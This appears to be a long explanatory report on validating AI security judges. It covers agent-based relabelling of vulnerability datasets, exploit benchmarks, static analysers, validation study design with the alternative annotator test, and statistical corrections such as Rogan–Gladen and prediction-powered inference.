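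The agent took three rounds to construct the trigger. In the first, its own test program made the bad write, so the error did not show a bug in zstd. In the second, it varied the buffer size across 19 compression levels and 40 kinds of input. In the third, it chose an input that made zstd start the table exactly when the buffer was full. Between rounds, the agent checks whether the function ran, whether the suspect line ran and whether the detector reported a violation, and uses the results to decide what to change.

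Next, the agent runs the same input on the vulnerable and fixed versions. The vulnerable version of zstd wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, and the fixed version returned an error code.

The last step is to attribute the fault to the labelled function. The detector located zstd's bad write in one function, and VulValidate does not attribute the fault to other functions merely because they are in the call chain. The agent therefore confirmed one label and corrected the other three.

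A failed attack alone is not enough to correct a label. The agent must have evidence that the function and the disputed line ran, that the attack targeted the suspected flaw, and that the detector could have noticed it. It must also explain from the source code why the function is not at fault. If any of this is missing, the label remains undecided.

| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
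|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Corrected | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Attacked but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| Not measured | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Number of labels | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |

Because some cases are unresolved, the share of correct labels in DiverseVul could be anywhere from 56% to 89%, even if every decision is right. The range for BigVul is narrower, from 40% to 57%. Zhang and Chen leave unresolved functions out of their corrected datasets, which is better than calling them safe. But excluding them favours flaws that an agent can trigger, so a judge's score on the remaining functions may not carry over to the excluded ones.

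Changing the labels can greatly alter how good a detector appears. LineVul, a detector trained on BigVul's original labels, had a precision of 91% against those labels, meaning that 91% of the functions it flagged were labelled vulnerable. Against the corrected labels, its precision was 47%. Leaving the relabelled functions out of the test raises this to 76%, so they explain much of the drop.

### Do people agree with VulValidate?

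Two reviewers checked 581 randomly chosen decisions. Their consensus supported 90.0% to 92.0% of the confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 92.6% to 99.0% of the corrections. In one mistaken correction, the agent changed a DiverseVul label even though the function contained an overflow both before and after the patch.

The reviewers were the paper's two authors. They did not see the agent's verdicts, but they had helped write the criteria and worked from inputs and logs the agent had produced. The review is therefore good evidence that the agent followed its rules, but weaker evidence that outside experts would reach the same verdicts. It also did not cover any of the undecided cases.

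Agreement with earlier human audits was much lower. On BigVul, the system's kappa was 0.55 with Risse and colleagues and 0.36 with Croft and colleagues. The two human teams also had a kappa of 0.55 with each other. On DiverseVul, the system's kappa with Risse and colleagues was 0.50.

Most of the BigVul disputes with Risse and colleagues were about which function to blame or whether the patch fixed a security problem at all. The system disagreed with Croft and colleagues on 20 of 63 functions, and in 11 of those it overturned a label they had accepted. For ten of the 11, the agent had recorded something about the whole commit that cast doubt on the label, for example that the commit reorganised a lot of code, changed only spacing or touched only test code.

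In the other nine cases, the system confirmed a flaw in a function that both human teams had rejected. However, VulValidate also confirms defects that are unrelated to the reported CVE or that an attacker may be unable to reach. The low kappas are therefore weak evidence against the system's tests and do not show that the human reviewers overlooked vulnerabilities.

### Exploits against whole programs

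For newly written code, researchers can prepare attacks in advance. In *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), models write complete web servers for 392 tasks, which combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Functional tests check that each server works, and then researchers run exploits written by security experts against it. The exploits use only the server's public interface and sometimes the files it leaves behind, so the same exploits work for every framework.

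One scenario is a calculator that receives an arithmetic expression such as `1 + 2*3` as text. The easy solution passes the text to `eval`, which runs it as code. The exploit sends code that runs an operating system command to get the current user's name. If the reply contains "root", the server has run the attacker's command, so confirming the vulnerability doesn't require a reviewer's opinion.

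The exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs from each of the 11 models, all from early 2025 or earlier. Vero and colleagues call the result an upper bound on security because a program that survives may still have a flaw that none of the exploits targeted.

Their exploits cover 13 CWE types, including SQL injection, path traversal and missing access checks. They don't cover cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send unwanted commands to another site. They also don't cover race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the timing of simultaneous operations, or response times that reveal secrets, as in PolarLearn's sign-in code.

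The choice of attacks also involves human judgment. All 28 scenarios list improper handling of exceptional conditions as a possible weakness. Some experts would call an unhandled error an ordinary bug, so someone had to decide how strictly to treat such errors before running any exploits.

An exploit can also fail because the program is broken. When Lunghi and colleagues gave models warnings from a static analyser during BaxBench tasks, one warning flagged a network setting that the tasks required. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which typically made the server unreachable from other machines. With one guidance method, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that the exploits broke into fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that worked also fell, from 66% to 48%. BaxBench's main score avoids this problem by counting only programs that both work and resist the exploits.

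### Flaws that do not cause a crash

Memory-error detectors such as AddressSanitizer work on any program because no program should write outside its own buffers. Other detectors catch arithmetic errors, memory leaks and some concurrency bugs. All of these detectors miss flaws in which the program runs normally but does something it should not.

Suppose the web shop fixes its SQL injection but lets any customer open invoice 1042 by typing that number into the address bar. The database returns one valid invoice and nothing crashes. A test can catch the flaw only if its author knows that invoice 1042 belongs to another customer and that customers may see only their own invoices.

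Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such flaws logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should behave. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For these bugs, VulValidate uses tests designed for the suspected flaw, such as checking whether the program granted access it should have refused. That works when a patch and a CVE record indicate which rule was broken, but a judge that reviews new code usually has neither.

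### Proofs that no input works

A mathematical proof can establish that no input of a certain kind causes a certain failure, which a failed search for such an input cannot. Proofs about software used to take experts years, but models have greatly reduced the effort. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and the company Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

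The work started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many unusual inputs to see if it crashes. A fuzz test tries only some of the possible inputs. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input under 64 MB causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). A separate program, the proof checker Rocq, verified each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

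EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of these proofs. They cover only those entry points and assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of Linux on RISC-V chips. The libraries may have other bugs. Claude also patched some of the bugs it found, and a proof about the patched code does not show that the earlier version was safe. A "safe" label based on these proofs would correctly rule out crashes under those conditions, but code with the invoice flaw could pass the same kind of proof.

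Proofs can cover richer properties if someone states them precisely. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Its agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a checker verified. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and describe how the processor behaves, and a mistake in those lines could let a flaw through.

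Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing the right specification and assumptions. They write for Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, so they have some interest in making this claim. But the Signal work supports it, because people guided the agent that wrote its specifications. Experts who disagree about what counts as a vulnerability would probably also disagree about what to prove.

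### Static analysers are a poor substitute

Static analysers take much less work than exploits or proofs, and researchers often use them as the reference. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) surveyed nine studies of secure code generation from 2025. Eight used static analysers, and four of those had no manual inspection.

To measure how reliable these tools are, Firouzi and Ghafari built a set of 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks. Each task targeted one CWE type. One trained student checked every program for that weakness, and another checked one program per task, with a kappa of 0.94. The reviewers found 61% of the programs secure. The table compares two widely used analysers with these labels:

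| Tool | Programs called secure | Flaws found | Alarms that were right | Reported match with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 60% | 54% | 52% | 65% |
| CodeQL | 80% | 34% | 67% | 61% |

Semgrep's total is almost exactly right because its errors cancel out. It missed roughly 200 flaws and raised roughly 200 false alarms.

A tool that never raised an alarm would match 61% of the labels, so even the reported match rates are less impressive than they look. Semgrep's kappa is only about 0.25. CodeQL's reported match rate is 61%, but its other published results imply about 68%, which puts its kappa somewhere between 0.10 and 0.26.

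One program that the reviewers found vulnerable, but neither analyser flagged, was meant to redirect users only to example.com. Its check could accept `https://example.com@evil.com`, which starts with the right name but leads to evil.com because browsers treat the text before the @ sign as a user name.

The human labels are also limited, because the reviewers looked only for the target weakness. A program they called secure may have other flaws, and some of the analysers' warnings about other weaknesses may have been correct. The high kappa measures agreement on the relatively easy question of whether a named weakness is present, and the reviewers may have calculated it after discussing their differences.

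Tests that run the code also show that static analysers perform poorly. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks with security tests, Lunghi and colleagues found that between 62% and 87% of working programs failed at least one test, depending on which model wrote them. Semgrep and another analyser, Bandit, flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs. On BaxBench, 39% of the DeepSeek programs that the analysers flagged were exploitable, compared with 41% of all DeepSeek's working programs, so a warning gave almost no information about whether a program was exploitable.

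Analysers are especially misleading as a reference when they have also guided the model. On RiskyPy, analyser guidance significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but the judge found a significant security gain in only two.

### What people still have to decide

Running the code can answer some of the questions behind a severity score. NVD rated the Webmin flaw as if an attack needed no login, and trying to exploit it without logging in could have exposed the mistake. If an exploit works from an ordinary account, the attacker does not need to be an administrator, but a failed exploit does not prove that administrator access is required, because another exploit might still work.

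The overall severity also depends on who uses the software and what it protects. For the MinIO flaw, the security firm and the maintainers could agree that the attack works and still disagree about how much the required token reduces the danger.

The threat model also has to come from people. A test that passes zero to `slice_size` will crash it every time, but the crash does not show whether an attacker can supply the zero or whether the maintainers would count that as an attack.

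People are also needed where tests give no answer. VulValidate reached no decision on 21 of the 200 functions in its BigVul and DiverseVul samples, which were also used by Risse and colleagues. The human reviewers gave a verdict on all 21, but those verdicts rest on expert opinion alone.

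## How should a validation study be designed?

A validation study should test the judge on the decision it will support and compare it with several independent reviewers who do that kind of work. The researchers should set the pass rule before they see any results. For many yes-or-no tasks, about 300 items and three reviewers are enough. Several validations described so far used 50 items, which is enough to recognise a bad judge but not to tell whether a decent one is as good as an expert.

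### Start with the decision

If a firm uses a judge to decide which code changes can skip human security review, the worst error is calling vulnerable code safe, so the study needs a precise estimate of how often that happens. A researcher who uses a judge to compare two coding models can tolerate more errors, as long as the judge makes them equally often on both models' code. A single agreement figure doesn't measure how often the judge calls vulnerable code safe, or whether its error rate differs between the two models.

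The next step is to write down the threat model and the definition of "vulnerable". The definition should settle questions on which earlier audits disagreed, such as whether a function counts as vulnerable if it only calls vulnerable code. The reviewers and the judge should get the same definition and the same code, or their disagreements may only reflect differences in what they were given.

A pilot shows where the definition is unclear. Nakamura and colleagues greatly raised agreement between human coders by making their instructions clearer. They advise researchers to apply their instructions by hand to a small random sample and revise them before labelling the rest. They also suggest running several models and having people read the texts the models disagree on. This takes little effort and helps find gaps in a definition, but those items should stay out of the test because they over-represent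 disputed code.

Reviewers can discuss the pilot items as long as they add whatever they decide to the written definition. Nakamura and colleagues avoided such discussions because the coders might have reached shared interpretations that the models weren't given.

### Choosing the items

The sample should cover the weakness types, languages and code sources that the judge will be used on. A judge might be good at detecting SQL injection, which is often visible in one line, but poor at detecting a missing access check. Recent or private code is best, since the model's training data may include well-known datasets and their labels.

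The sample also needs plenty of code that the judge calls safe. Without it, nobody can find out what the judge misses, which is the gap in the Glasswing figures. One method is to run the judge on a large body of code and then sample separately from its "vulnerable" and "safe" verdicts. Suppose it flags 500 of 5,000 programs and the researchers draw 150 from each group:

| Judge's verdict | Programs | Sampled | Reviewers: vulnerable | Estimated total vulnerable |
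|---|---|---|---|---|
| vulnerable | 500 | 150 | 120 | 400 |
| safe | 4,500 | 150 | 9 | 270 |

The judge caught 120 of the 129 vulnerable programs in the sample, or 93%. But each sampled program in the "safe" row represents 30 programs, while each one in the "vulnerable" row represents 3.3. With these weights, the judge's sensitivity is 400/670, or 60%. That estimate depends mainly on the nine vulnerable programs the judge missed, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. Sampling more programs from the "safe" row would make the estimate more precise.

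Researchers should test the judge on items they did not use to tune the prompt. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tried 18 models with five prompting techniques on 20 datasets. The models passed a test for replacing a human annotator in 35% of cases with the default technique, and in 47% when each model used its best one. If researchers choose the prompt and test the judge on the same items, part of such a gain may be luck, because they will tend to pick whichever wording happens to fit those labels.

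Splitting the tuning and test items by project is safer than splitting them by function, because functions from one project share code and conventions. The researchers should also fix the model version, prompt and settings before the test starts.

### Collecting the labels

The reviewers should be people who review code for security at work. Preferably, they should not be the study's authors, who already know the definition's intended meaning.

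Reviewers should label every item independently of one another and without seeing the judge's verdict, which could bias them towards it. The researchers should save these labels before any discussion, because the labels agreed on afterwards don't show how difficult the items were.

Asking for a one-sentence explanation with each label, naming the attack or the missing fact, helps researchers later tell errors from differences in strictness and from missing information.

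Several weeks later, each reviewer should label about a tenth of the items again, to show how often reviewers contradict themselves. Model judges' scores also vary from one run to the next, as *Rating Roulette* measured, so researchers should run the judge several times on each item and report how often its verdict changes. The judge's official score should come from the set-up that the firm will use, whether that is a single run or a majority vote over five runs.

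### One answer, or every acceptable answer?

The design of the answer form can change which judge ranks highest. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare forced-choice forms, where raters pick one answer, with response-set forms, where they mark every answer they consider reasonable.

Researchers can combine either kind of label in two ways, which leads to different measures of agreement:

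| Form | Combined label for an item | Comparison with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| forced choice | the most common answer | how often the two match, or kappa |
| forced choice | the share of raters who picked each answer | the distance between the two sets of shares |
| response set | every answer that enough raters marked | how far the judge's answers fall within that set |
| response set | the share of raters who marked each answer | the squared difference between the shares |

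Guerdan and colleagues recommend the last measure. An invented example shows why this measure can reverse a ranking. Ten reviewers look at the function `slice_size`, which crashes if a caller passes it a zero. Four think only "safe" is defensible, because callers should check their inputs. The other six find both answers defensible, but pick "safe" if they have to choose.

Judge A always marks only "safe". Judge B marks both "safe" and "vulnerable" in 60% of its runs and only "safe" in the other 40%. When Judge B has to choose one answer in a case where it would mark both, it chooses "vulnerable".

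| | Picks "vulnerable" | Marks "vulnerable" | Marks "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Judge A | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Judge B | 60% | 60% | 100% |

Judge A matches the reviewers perfectly on the forced-choice form but has a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36 on the response-set form. Judge B's most common answer on the forced-choice form is wrong, but it matches the reviewers perfectly on the response-set form. A firm that wants to inspect any code most reviewers consider possibly vulnerable should choose judge B.

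Forced-choice labels alone cannot show whether reviewers had doubts. All ten reviewers might pick "safe" even if every one of them had doubts, just as they would if none did. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can infer response sets from forced choices only if the instructions tell raters what to do when more than one answer seems reasonable.

In a test with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse in later use than judges selected with response sets. One of the largest ranking reversals was in detecting toxic comments. In a version of the experiment with eight models, forced choice ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh. Response sets ranked Mistral Small first, and Sonnet's decisions about which comments to block were about 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small's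 were.

These results depend on an assumption, because the researchers did not collect response sets from human raters. They started from real forced-choice labels and assumed some probability that a rater who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Sonnet was the better judge if that probability was zero, but the ranking reversed once the probability reached 30%. The corresponding probability for five of the models was between 4% and 44%.

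None of the tasks involved code. A figure of 30% seems quite plausible for isolated functions, where reviewers have to guess what the callers do, but less plausible for whole programs. The experiments also assume the probability is the same for every item in a task, which is unlikely for code.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest remedy is to add a "cannot decide" answer and define it. Reviewers could use it whenever the code is exploitable only if some fact they cannot see is true. They need a separate answer for running out of time. The judge should have the same options.

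Response sets suit severity ratings better, since a reviewer may well accept two neighbouring bands. Collecting them takes more effort, but researchers don't need them for every item. Guerdan and colleagues found that 100 items with both kinds of label were enough to estimate the remaining response sets and select judges that were nearly as good.

### Could the judge replace a reviewer?

The alternative annotator test gives a yes-or-no answer to this question. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether the judge represents the rest of a panel about as well as each of its members does. For categories such as "vulnerable" and "safe", the test works as follows:

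1. Leave out one reviewer. For each item, find the share of the remaining reviewers whom the judge matches, and the share whom the left-out reviewer matches.
2. Whoever has the higher share wins the item, and a tie counts for both. The judge's advantage probability, ρ_judge, is the share of items that it wins or ties. Calculate ρ_reviewer in the same way.
3. Test whether the judge is worse than the reviewer by at least a margin ε.
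4. Repeat this for every reviewer, and correct the p-values for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives.
5. Count the reviewers against whom the judge succeeds. It passes the test if they make up at least half of the panel.

The hypothesis test in the third step is

```
H0: ρ_judge ≤ ρ_reviewer − ε
H1: ρ_judge > ρ_reviewer − ε
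t = (mean of d − ε) / (s / √n)
```

For each of the n items, d is 1 if only the reviewer wins, −1 if only the judge wins, and 0 if they tie. The standard deviation of d across the items is s. A strongly negative t is evidence that the judge is good enough.

The margin ε accounts for a model being much cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert panels, 0.15 for other trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because the saving is greatest when the model replaces an expert.

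The RiskyPy labels, reconstructed earlier, can serve as an example, although two experts are fewer than the recommended three. The first test leaves out the first expert and compares both that expert and the judge with the second expert. The judge matches the second expert on eight programs where the first expert does not, and the first expert matches the second on five where the judge does not. The other 37 programs are ties, which count for both, so ρ_judge is 45/50 = 0.90 and ρ_reviewer is 42/50 = 0.84. With ε = 0.1, t is −2.2 and the p-value is about 0.016. When the second expert is left out instead, the p-value is about 0.010. Both results remain significant after the correction, so the judge passes.

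This pass means little, because a judge can pass easily when the two experts disagree so often. Calderon and colleagues recognise the problem and ask researchers to report how well the panel agrees. If agreement is low, they recommend using more items and setting ε to at most 0.1. The RiskyPy judge would still pass with that ε.

The margin for experts, ε = 0.2, is also generous. Suppose that three experts label 100 programs, all agree on 70, and are each the lone dissenter on ten. Any two of them then agree on 80% of the programs. Suppose also that a judge contradicts all three experts on 16 of the 70 undisputed programs and sides with the majority in six of each expert's ten dissents. The judge agrees with an expert only 70% of the time on average, but it passes against all three. To pass with ε = 0.1, it could contradict the experts on at most eight of the undisputed programs.

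Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes as one consideration. A missed vulnerability can be very expensive, so 0.1 is a more sensible default for security than 0.2.

When vulnerable code is rare, even a useless judge can pass. Suppose that the three experts unanimously call eight of 100 programs vulnerable, and each also flags two that the others call safe. A judge that calls everything safe ties with each expert on most programs and passes with ε = 0.2. It fails if the items are weighted so that "vulnerable" and "safe" count equally overall. Calderon and colleagues found a real case in which people rated whether summaries were consistent with their source and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 was the only model whose scores were similarly lopsided, and the only one they single out as passing on that aspect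 without examples in its prompt.

### What the test assumes about the panel

The test by Calderon and colleagues treats the panel's collective answer as a stand-in for the truth. They prove that, when answers are categories, the best possible judge under this test always gives the majority answer. A judge therefore scores lower when it finds a flaw that the whole panel missed. Adding items with executable evidence is useful because they can show whether the panel misses such flaws.

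The test also gives every reviewer's opinion equal weight, unless the researchers assign quality scores. It needs at least 30 items per reviewer for the t-test to be valid, and the items must be a random sample of those the judge will evaluate. If a firm has only one senior security engineer, researchers can use a variant of the test to compare whether the judge or an ordinary software engineer more closely matches that person's assessments.

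Results can vary between parts of a task. On images of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on colour features but did poorly on shape features. A study of five weakness types should therefore test each type separately. With three reviewers, that makes 15 comparisons, and the correction in the fourth step should cover them all.

According to Omar and colleagues, the test also requires the same people to label every item, which is hard to arrange when each item takes 15 minutes. Their alternative needs only several labels per item, which can come from anyone in the pool. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with at least three human labels for each, then replaces one of each item's labels with the judge's answer. Each time, it compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus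 alpha) by no more than 10%.

That is much stricter than a margin of 0.2. If half of the programs in the 100-program example are vulnerable, alpha among the three experts is about 0.60, so their disagreement is about 0.40 and is allowed to rise to 0.44. Adding the judge to the panel would raise it to about 0.53, so the judge would clearly fail. In simulations where Omar and colleagues knew whether the model was better than the humans, their test was also correct more often than the older one. They recommend it only if alpha among the humans is at least 0.2, because a panel with less agreement has little for the judge to reproduce.

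### How many items?

The two RiskyPy experts agreed on 66% of 50 programs, with a kappa of 0.361 and a chance agreement of 0.468. The 95% margins of error are approximately

```
agreement: 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 50) = 0.13
kappa:     0.13 / (1 − 0.468)         = 0.25
```

Their true agreement could therefore be anywhere from 53% to 79%, and their kappa from 0.11 to 0.61. The low end is close to chance, and the high end is about the level of agreement in the audits of functions from real projects. A study would need about 345 programs to estimate agreement to within five points, and about 305 to estimate kappa to within 0.1.

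To compare a judge with an expert, researchers can score both against the same reference label, which must not include that expert's own vote. Items on which both match the reference, or neither does, reveal no difference. Suppose that exactly one of them matches it on 20% of items. The table shows how many items a study needs for an 80% chance of reaching each conclusion:

| True difference | Conclusion | Items |
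|---|---|---|
| none | the judge is less than 20 points worse | 31 |
| none | the judge is less than 10 points worse | 124 |
| none | the judge is less than 5 points worse | 495 |
| judge 10 points worse | the two differ | 155 |
| judge 5 points worse | the two differ | 625 |

The first three rows use a one-sided test and the others a two-sided test, both at the 5% level. Calderon and colleagues found similar results. With ε = 0.2, the best models usually began to pass before 100 items, and in half of the datasets before 50. With ε = 0.1, they typically needed 100 to 150 items, but in three of the ten datasets the best model failed regardless of the number of items.

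A validation on 50 items can support only the claim that a judge is not drastically worse than an expert. A study of a few hundred items cannot reliably rank two judges that differ by two or three points.

### More items or more reviewers?

For a fixed number of labels, labeling more items gives a more precise estimate of average agreement. Suppose that 95% of reviewers agree with the judge on 70% of items, and 40% agree with it on the rest. With 600 labels, researchers could collect one label on each of 600 items, for a margin of error of 3.3 points, or labels from three reviewers on each of 200 items, for a margin of 4.4 points.

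The loss of precision is small, and the extra labels make other analyses possible. With one label per item, researchers cannot measure how well reviewers agree, so they have nothing to compare the judge with. Two labels let them measure agreement but not settle disputes. With three, most disputed items have a majority, and researchers can run either replacement test.

Additional reviewers are also more useful when reviewers differ in strictness, as the two RiskyPy experts did. Having those two label 5,000 programs would measure the gap between them more precisely, but only adding reviewers could show which of them is closer to the typical reviewer. Additional reviewers are also more useful when an item takes a lot of work to prepare, for example because someone has to get an old program running first. Another label on an existing item may then take much less work than a new item.

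A sensible rule is to start with three reviewers and spend the rest of the budget on items. If the pilot shows that reviewers flag very different shares of the code, the researchers should first try to improve the definition, then recruit more reviewers if the gap remains.

### A worked plan

Suppose a firm's coding agents made 4,000 small changes to its web services last quarter, and human security reviewers reviewed all of them. The firm wants to let a change skip this review if a judge classifies it as safe. When the researchers run the judge on all 4,000 changes, it flags 1,000 and passes 3,000.

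The test sample mixes 200 randomly chosen changes that the judge passed with 100 that it flagged. The researchers balance each group across services and across types of code, such as sign-in, database queries and file handling. They use another 40 changes, from services that don't appear in the test, to run the pilot and tune the prompt.

Three security reviewers from outside the project team label every change as "vulnerable", "safe" or "cannot decide". They can read the whole repository but cannot see the judge's verdicts. Each label takes about 15 minutes, the limit that Risse and colleagues set for single functions. The pilot will show whether that is enough time.

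| Stage | Changes | Hours for all three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot labels | 40 | 30 |
| Discussion of the pilot and the definition | – | 12 |
| Independent labels | 300 | 225 |
| Second labels, six weeks later | 30 | 22.5 |
| Discussion of disputed changes, ten minutes each | about 75 | 37.5 |
| Total | | 327 |

Each reviewer therefore works for about 109 hours, or nearly three working weeks. The researchers calculate the reviewers' agreement from their independent labels. The reviewers then discuss the labels, still without knowing the judge's verdicts, and the researchers use the majority label after discussion as the reference.

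That discussion is important because reviewers' mistakes could make a good judge fail validation. If each reviewer independently did not label 10% of safe changes "safe", two of the three would make this mistake on about 3% of safe changes. Even a perfect judge would then appear to have passed five or six bad changes out of 200.

The firm writes down the following rule before the labelling starts. The judge passes if it meets all three conditions:

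- At most four of the 200 changes it passed lack a majority for "safe".
- At least 59 of the 100 changes it flagged have a majority for "vulnerable".
- It passes the alternative annotator test against at least two of the three reviewers, with ε = 0.1 and equal total weight for each kind of label.

If the reviewers' alpha is below 0.4, the result is inconclusive whatever the judge's score. The RiskyPy experts had a kappa of 0.361, so they would probably have missed this threshold.

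Finding no more than four bad changes implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the changes the judge passes are bad. A "cannot decide" label counts against the judge because the firm would want a person to look at that change. Another firm might treat those cases differently, and could use the separate labels to recalculate the result.

The second condition prevents the judge from passing validation simply because vulnerable changes are rare. It also implies that more than half of the judge's flags are correct. Together, the first two conditions mean that the judge flags at least about 500 vulnerable changes and misses at most about 150, so its sensitivity is roughly 77% or better. The firm may well want higher sensitivity, in which case it should tighten the limits before the study begins.

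The third condition checks whether the judge is nearly as good as a reviewer. If about 75 of the 300 changes are vulnerable, the weighting makes the sample as informative as 225 equally weighted items. Calderon and colleagues typically needed fewer, 100 to 150 items, with this margin.

The plan could still reject a good judge. If 1% of the changes the judge passes are actually bad, it has a 95% chance of meeting the first condition, but if 2% are bad, the chance falls to 63%. Doubling the sample of passed changes to 400, with a limit of 12 bad ones, would raise the chance in the 2% case to about 94%, but would take another 150 hours of labelling.

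If the judge fails, the researchers can study its errors and revise the prompt, but they will then have used those 300 changes for tuning and will need a new sample to test the revised judge.

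## How should scores from an imperfect judge be reported?

A paper that relies on a security judge should report both the share of code the judge flags and a corrected estimate of the share that is really insecure. The correction requires expert labels on a random sample of the same code, and comparing models requires such a sample from each one. Because no correction can determine which expert's standard of "insecure" is right, the paper should report results under more than one standard.

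### How errors distort the insecure rate

The share of programs that a judge flags depends on its errors as well as on the code:

```
observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)
```

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, this gives:

| Programs that are insecure | Programs the judge flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 26.5% |
| 30% | 39.5% |
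| 57% | 57% |
| 80% | 72% |

When few programs are insecure, the judge overstates the rate of insecure programs because false alarms on the many safe ones outnumber the flaws it misses. When most are insecure, missed flaws outnumber false alarms and the judge understates the rate. These errors also shrink the measured differences between coding models, so two models with true rates of 10% and 30% appear 13 points apart instead of 20.

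### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the same equation for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

```
true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language model judges. If the judge above flags 40% of programs, the corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.20)/(0.85 − 0.20), or about 31%. For example, if 308 of 1,000 programs are insecure, the judge would flag about 262 of those and 138 of the 692 safe ones. That is 400 flags in total, about a third of them false alarms.

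The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and vulnerable code at the same rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails when J is 0, because the verdicts then contain no information about the true rate. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other numbers.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If the same judge flagged only 15% of programs, the corrected rate would be −8%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that negative estimates are common in surveys of COVID-19 infection. A researcher who gets a negative estimate should report it rather than quietly replace it with zero. It may be due to sampling error, but it may also mean that the judge raises fewer false alarms on this code than on the code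 used to validate it.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, yet several standard intervals treat them as known, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues use a variance that includes all three sources of error:

```
variance = [ p(1 − p)/n
           + (1 − r)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m_safe
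           + r² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m_vulnerable ] / J²
```

Here p is the observed rate, r is the corrected rate and n is the number of programs judged. The m terms are the numbers of safe and vulnerable programs used to measure the judge's errors. Suppose the judge flagged 400 of 1,000 programs, and that experts had labelled another 100 vulnerable and 100 safe ones:

| Rate | Estimate | 95% interval |
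|---|---|---|
| raw | 40% | 37% to 43% |
| corrected, error rates treated as exact | 31% | 26% to 35% |
| corrected, error rates treated as estimates | 31% | 21% to 41% |

Lee and colleagues also recommend an adjustment for small samples, which moves the last interval to about 20% to 40%. The raw interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

Running the judge on 100,000 programs instead of 1,000 would only reduce the margin from ten points to nine, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 expert labels. About two thirds of it comes from estimating specificity. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, 127 would go to safe programs and 73 to vulnerable ones. That would reduce the margin by only half a point, and researchers rarely know which programs are safe before experts have labelled them.

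### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. Experts label a random sample, which shows how far the judge's rate is from theirs. Researchers then subtract that gap from the judge's rate on everything else:

```
estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled programs
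           − (judge's rate − experts' rate, both on labelled programs)
```

Suppose experts label 200 randomly chosen programs and call 66 of them (33%) insecure. The judge flags 84 of the 200 (42%), including 56 of those 66, so its rate is nine points too high. If it flags 40% of another 1,000 programs, subtracting those nine points gives an estimate that 31% are insecure.

A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ that controls how much the judge counts:

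```
estimate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled programs
                                − judge's rate on labelled programs)
```

This is the original method when λ = 1, and it does not use the judge's verdicts when λ = 0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate even if the judge is biased. The best λ is higher when the judge's verdicts follow the experts' labels more closely. In this example it is about 0.48.

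The methods give quite different margins of error on the same data:

| Method | Estimate | Margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| judge alone | 40% | ±3.0 points, ignoring the judge's errors |
| 200 expert labels alone | 33% | ±6.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 30% | ±9.8 |
| prediction-powered inference | 31% | ±6.6 |
| PPI++ | 32% | ±5.4 |

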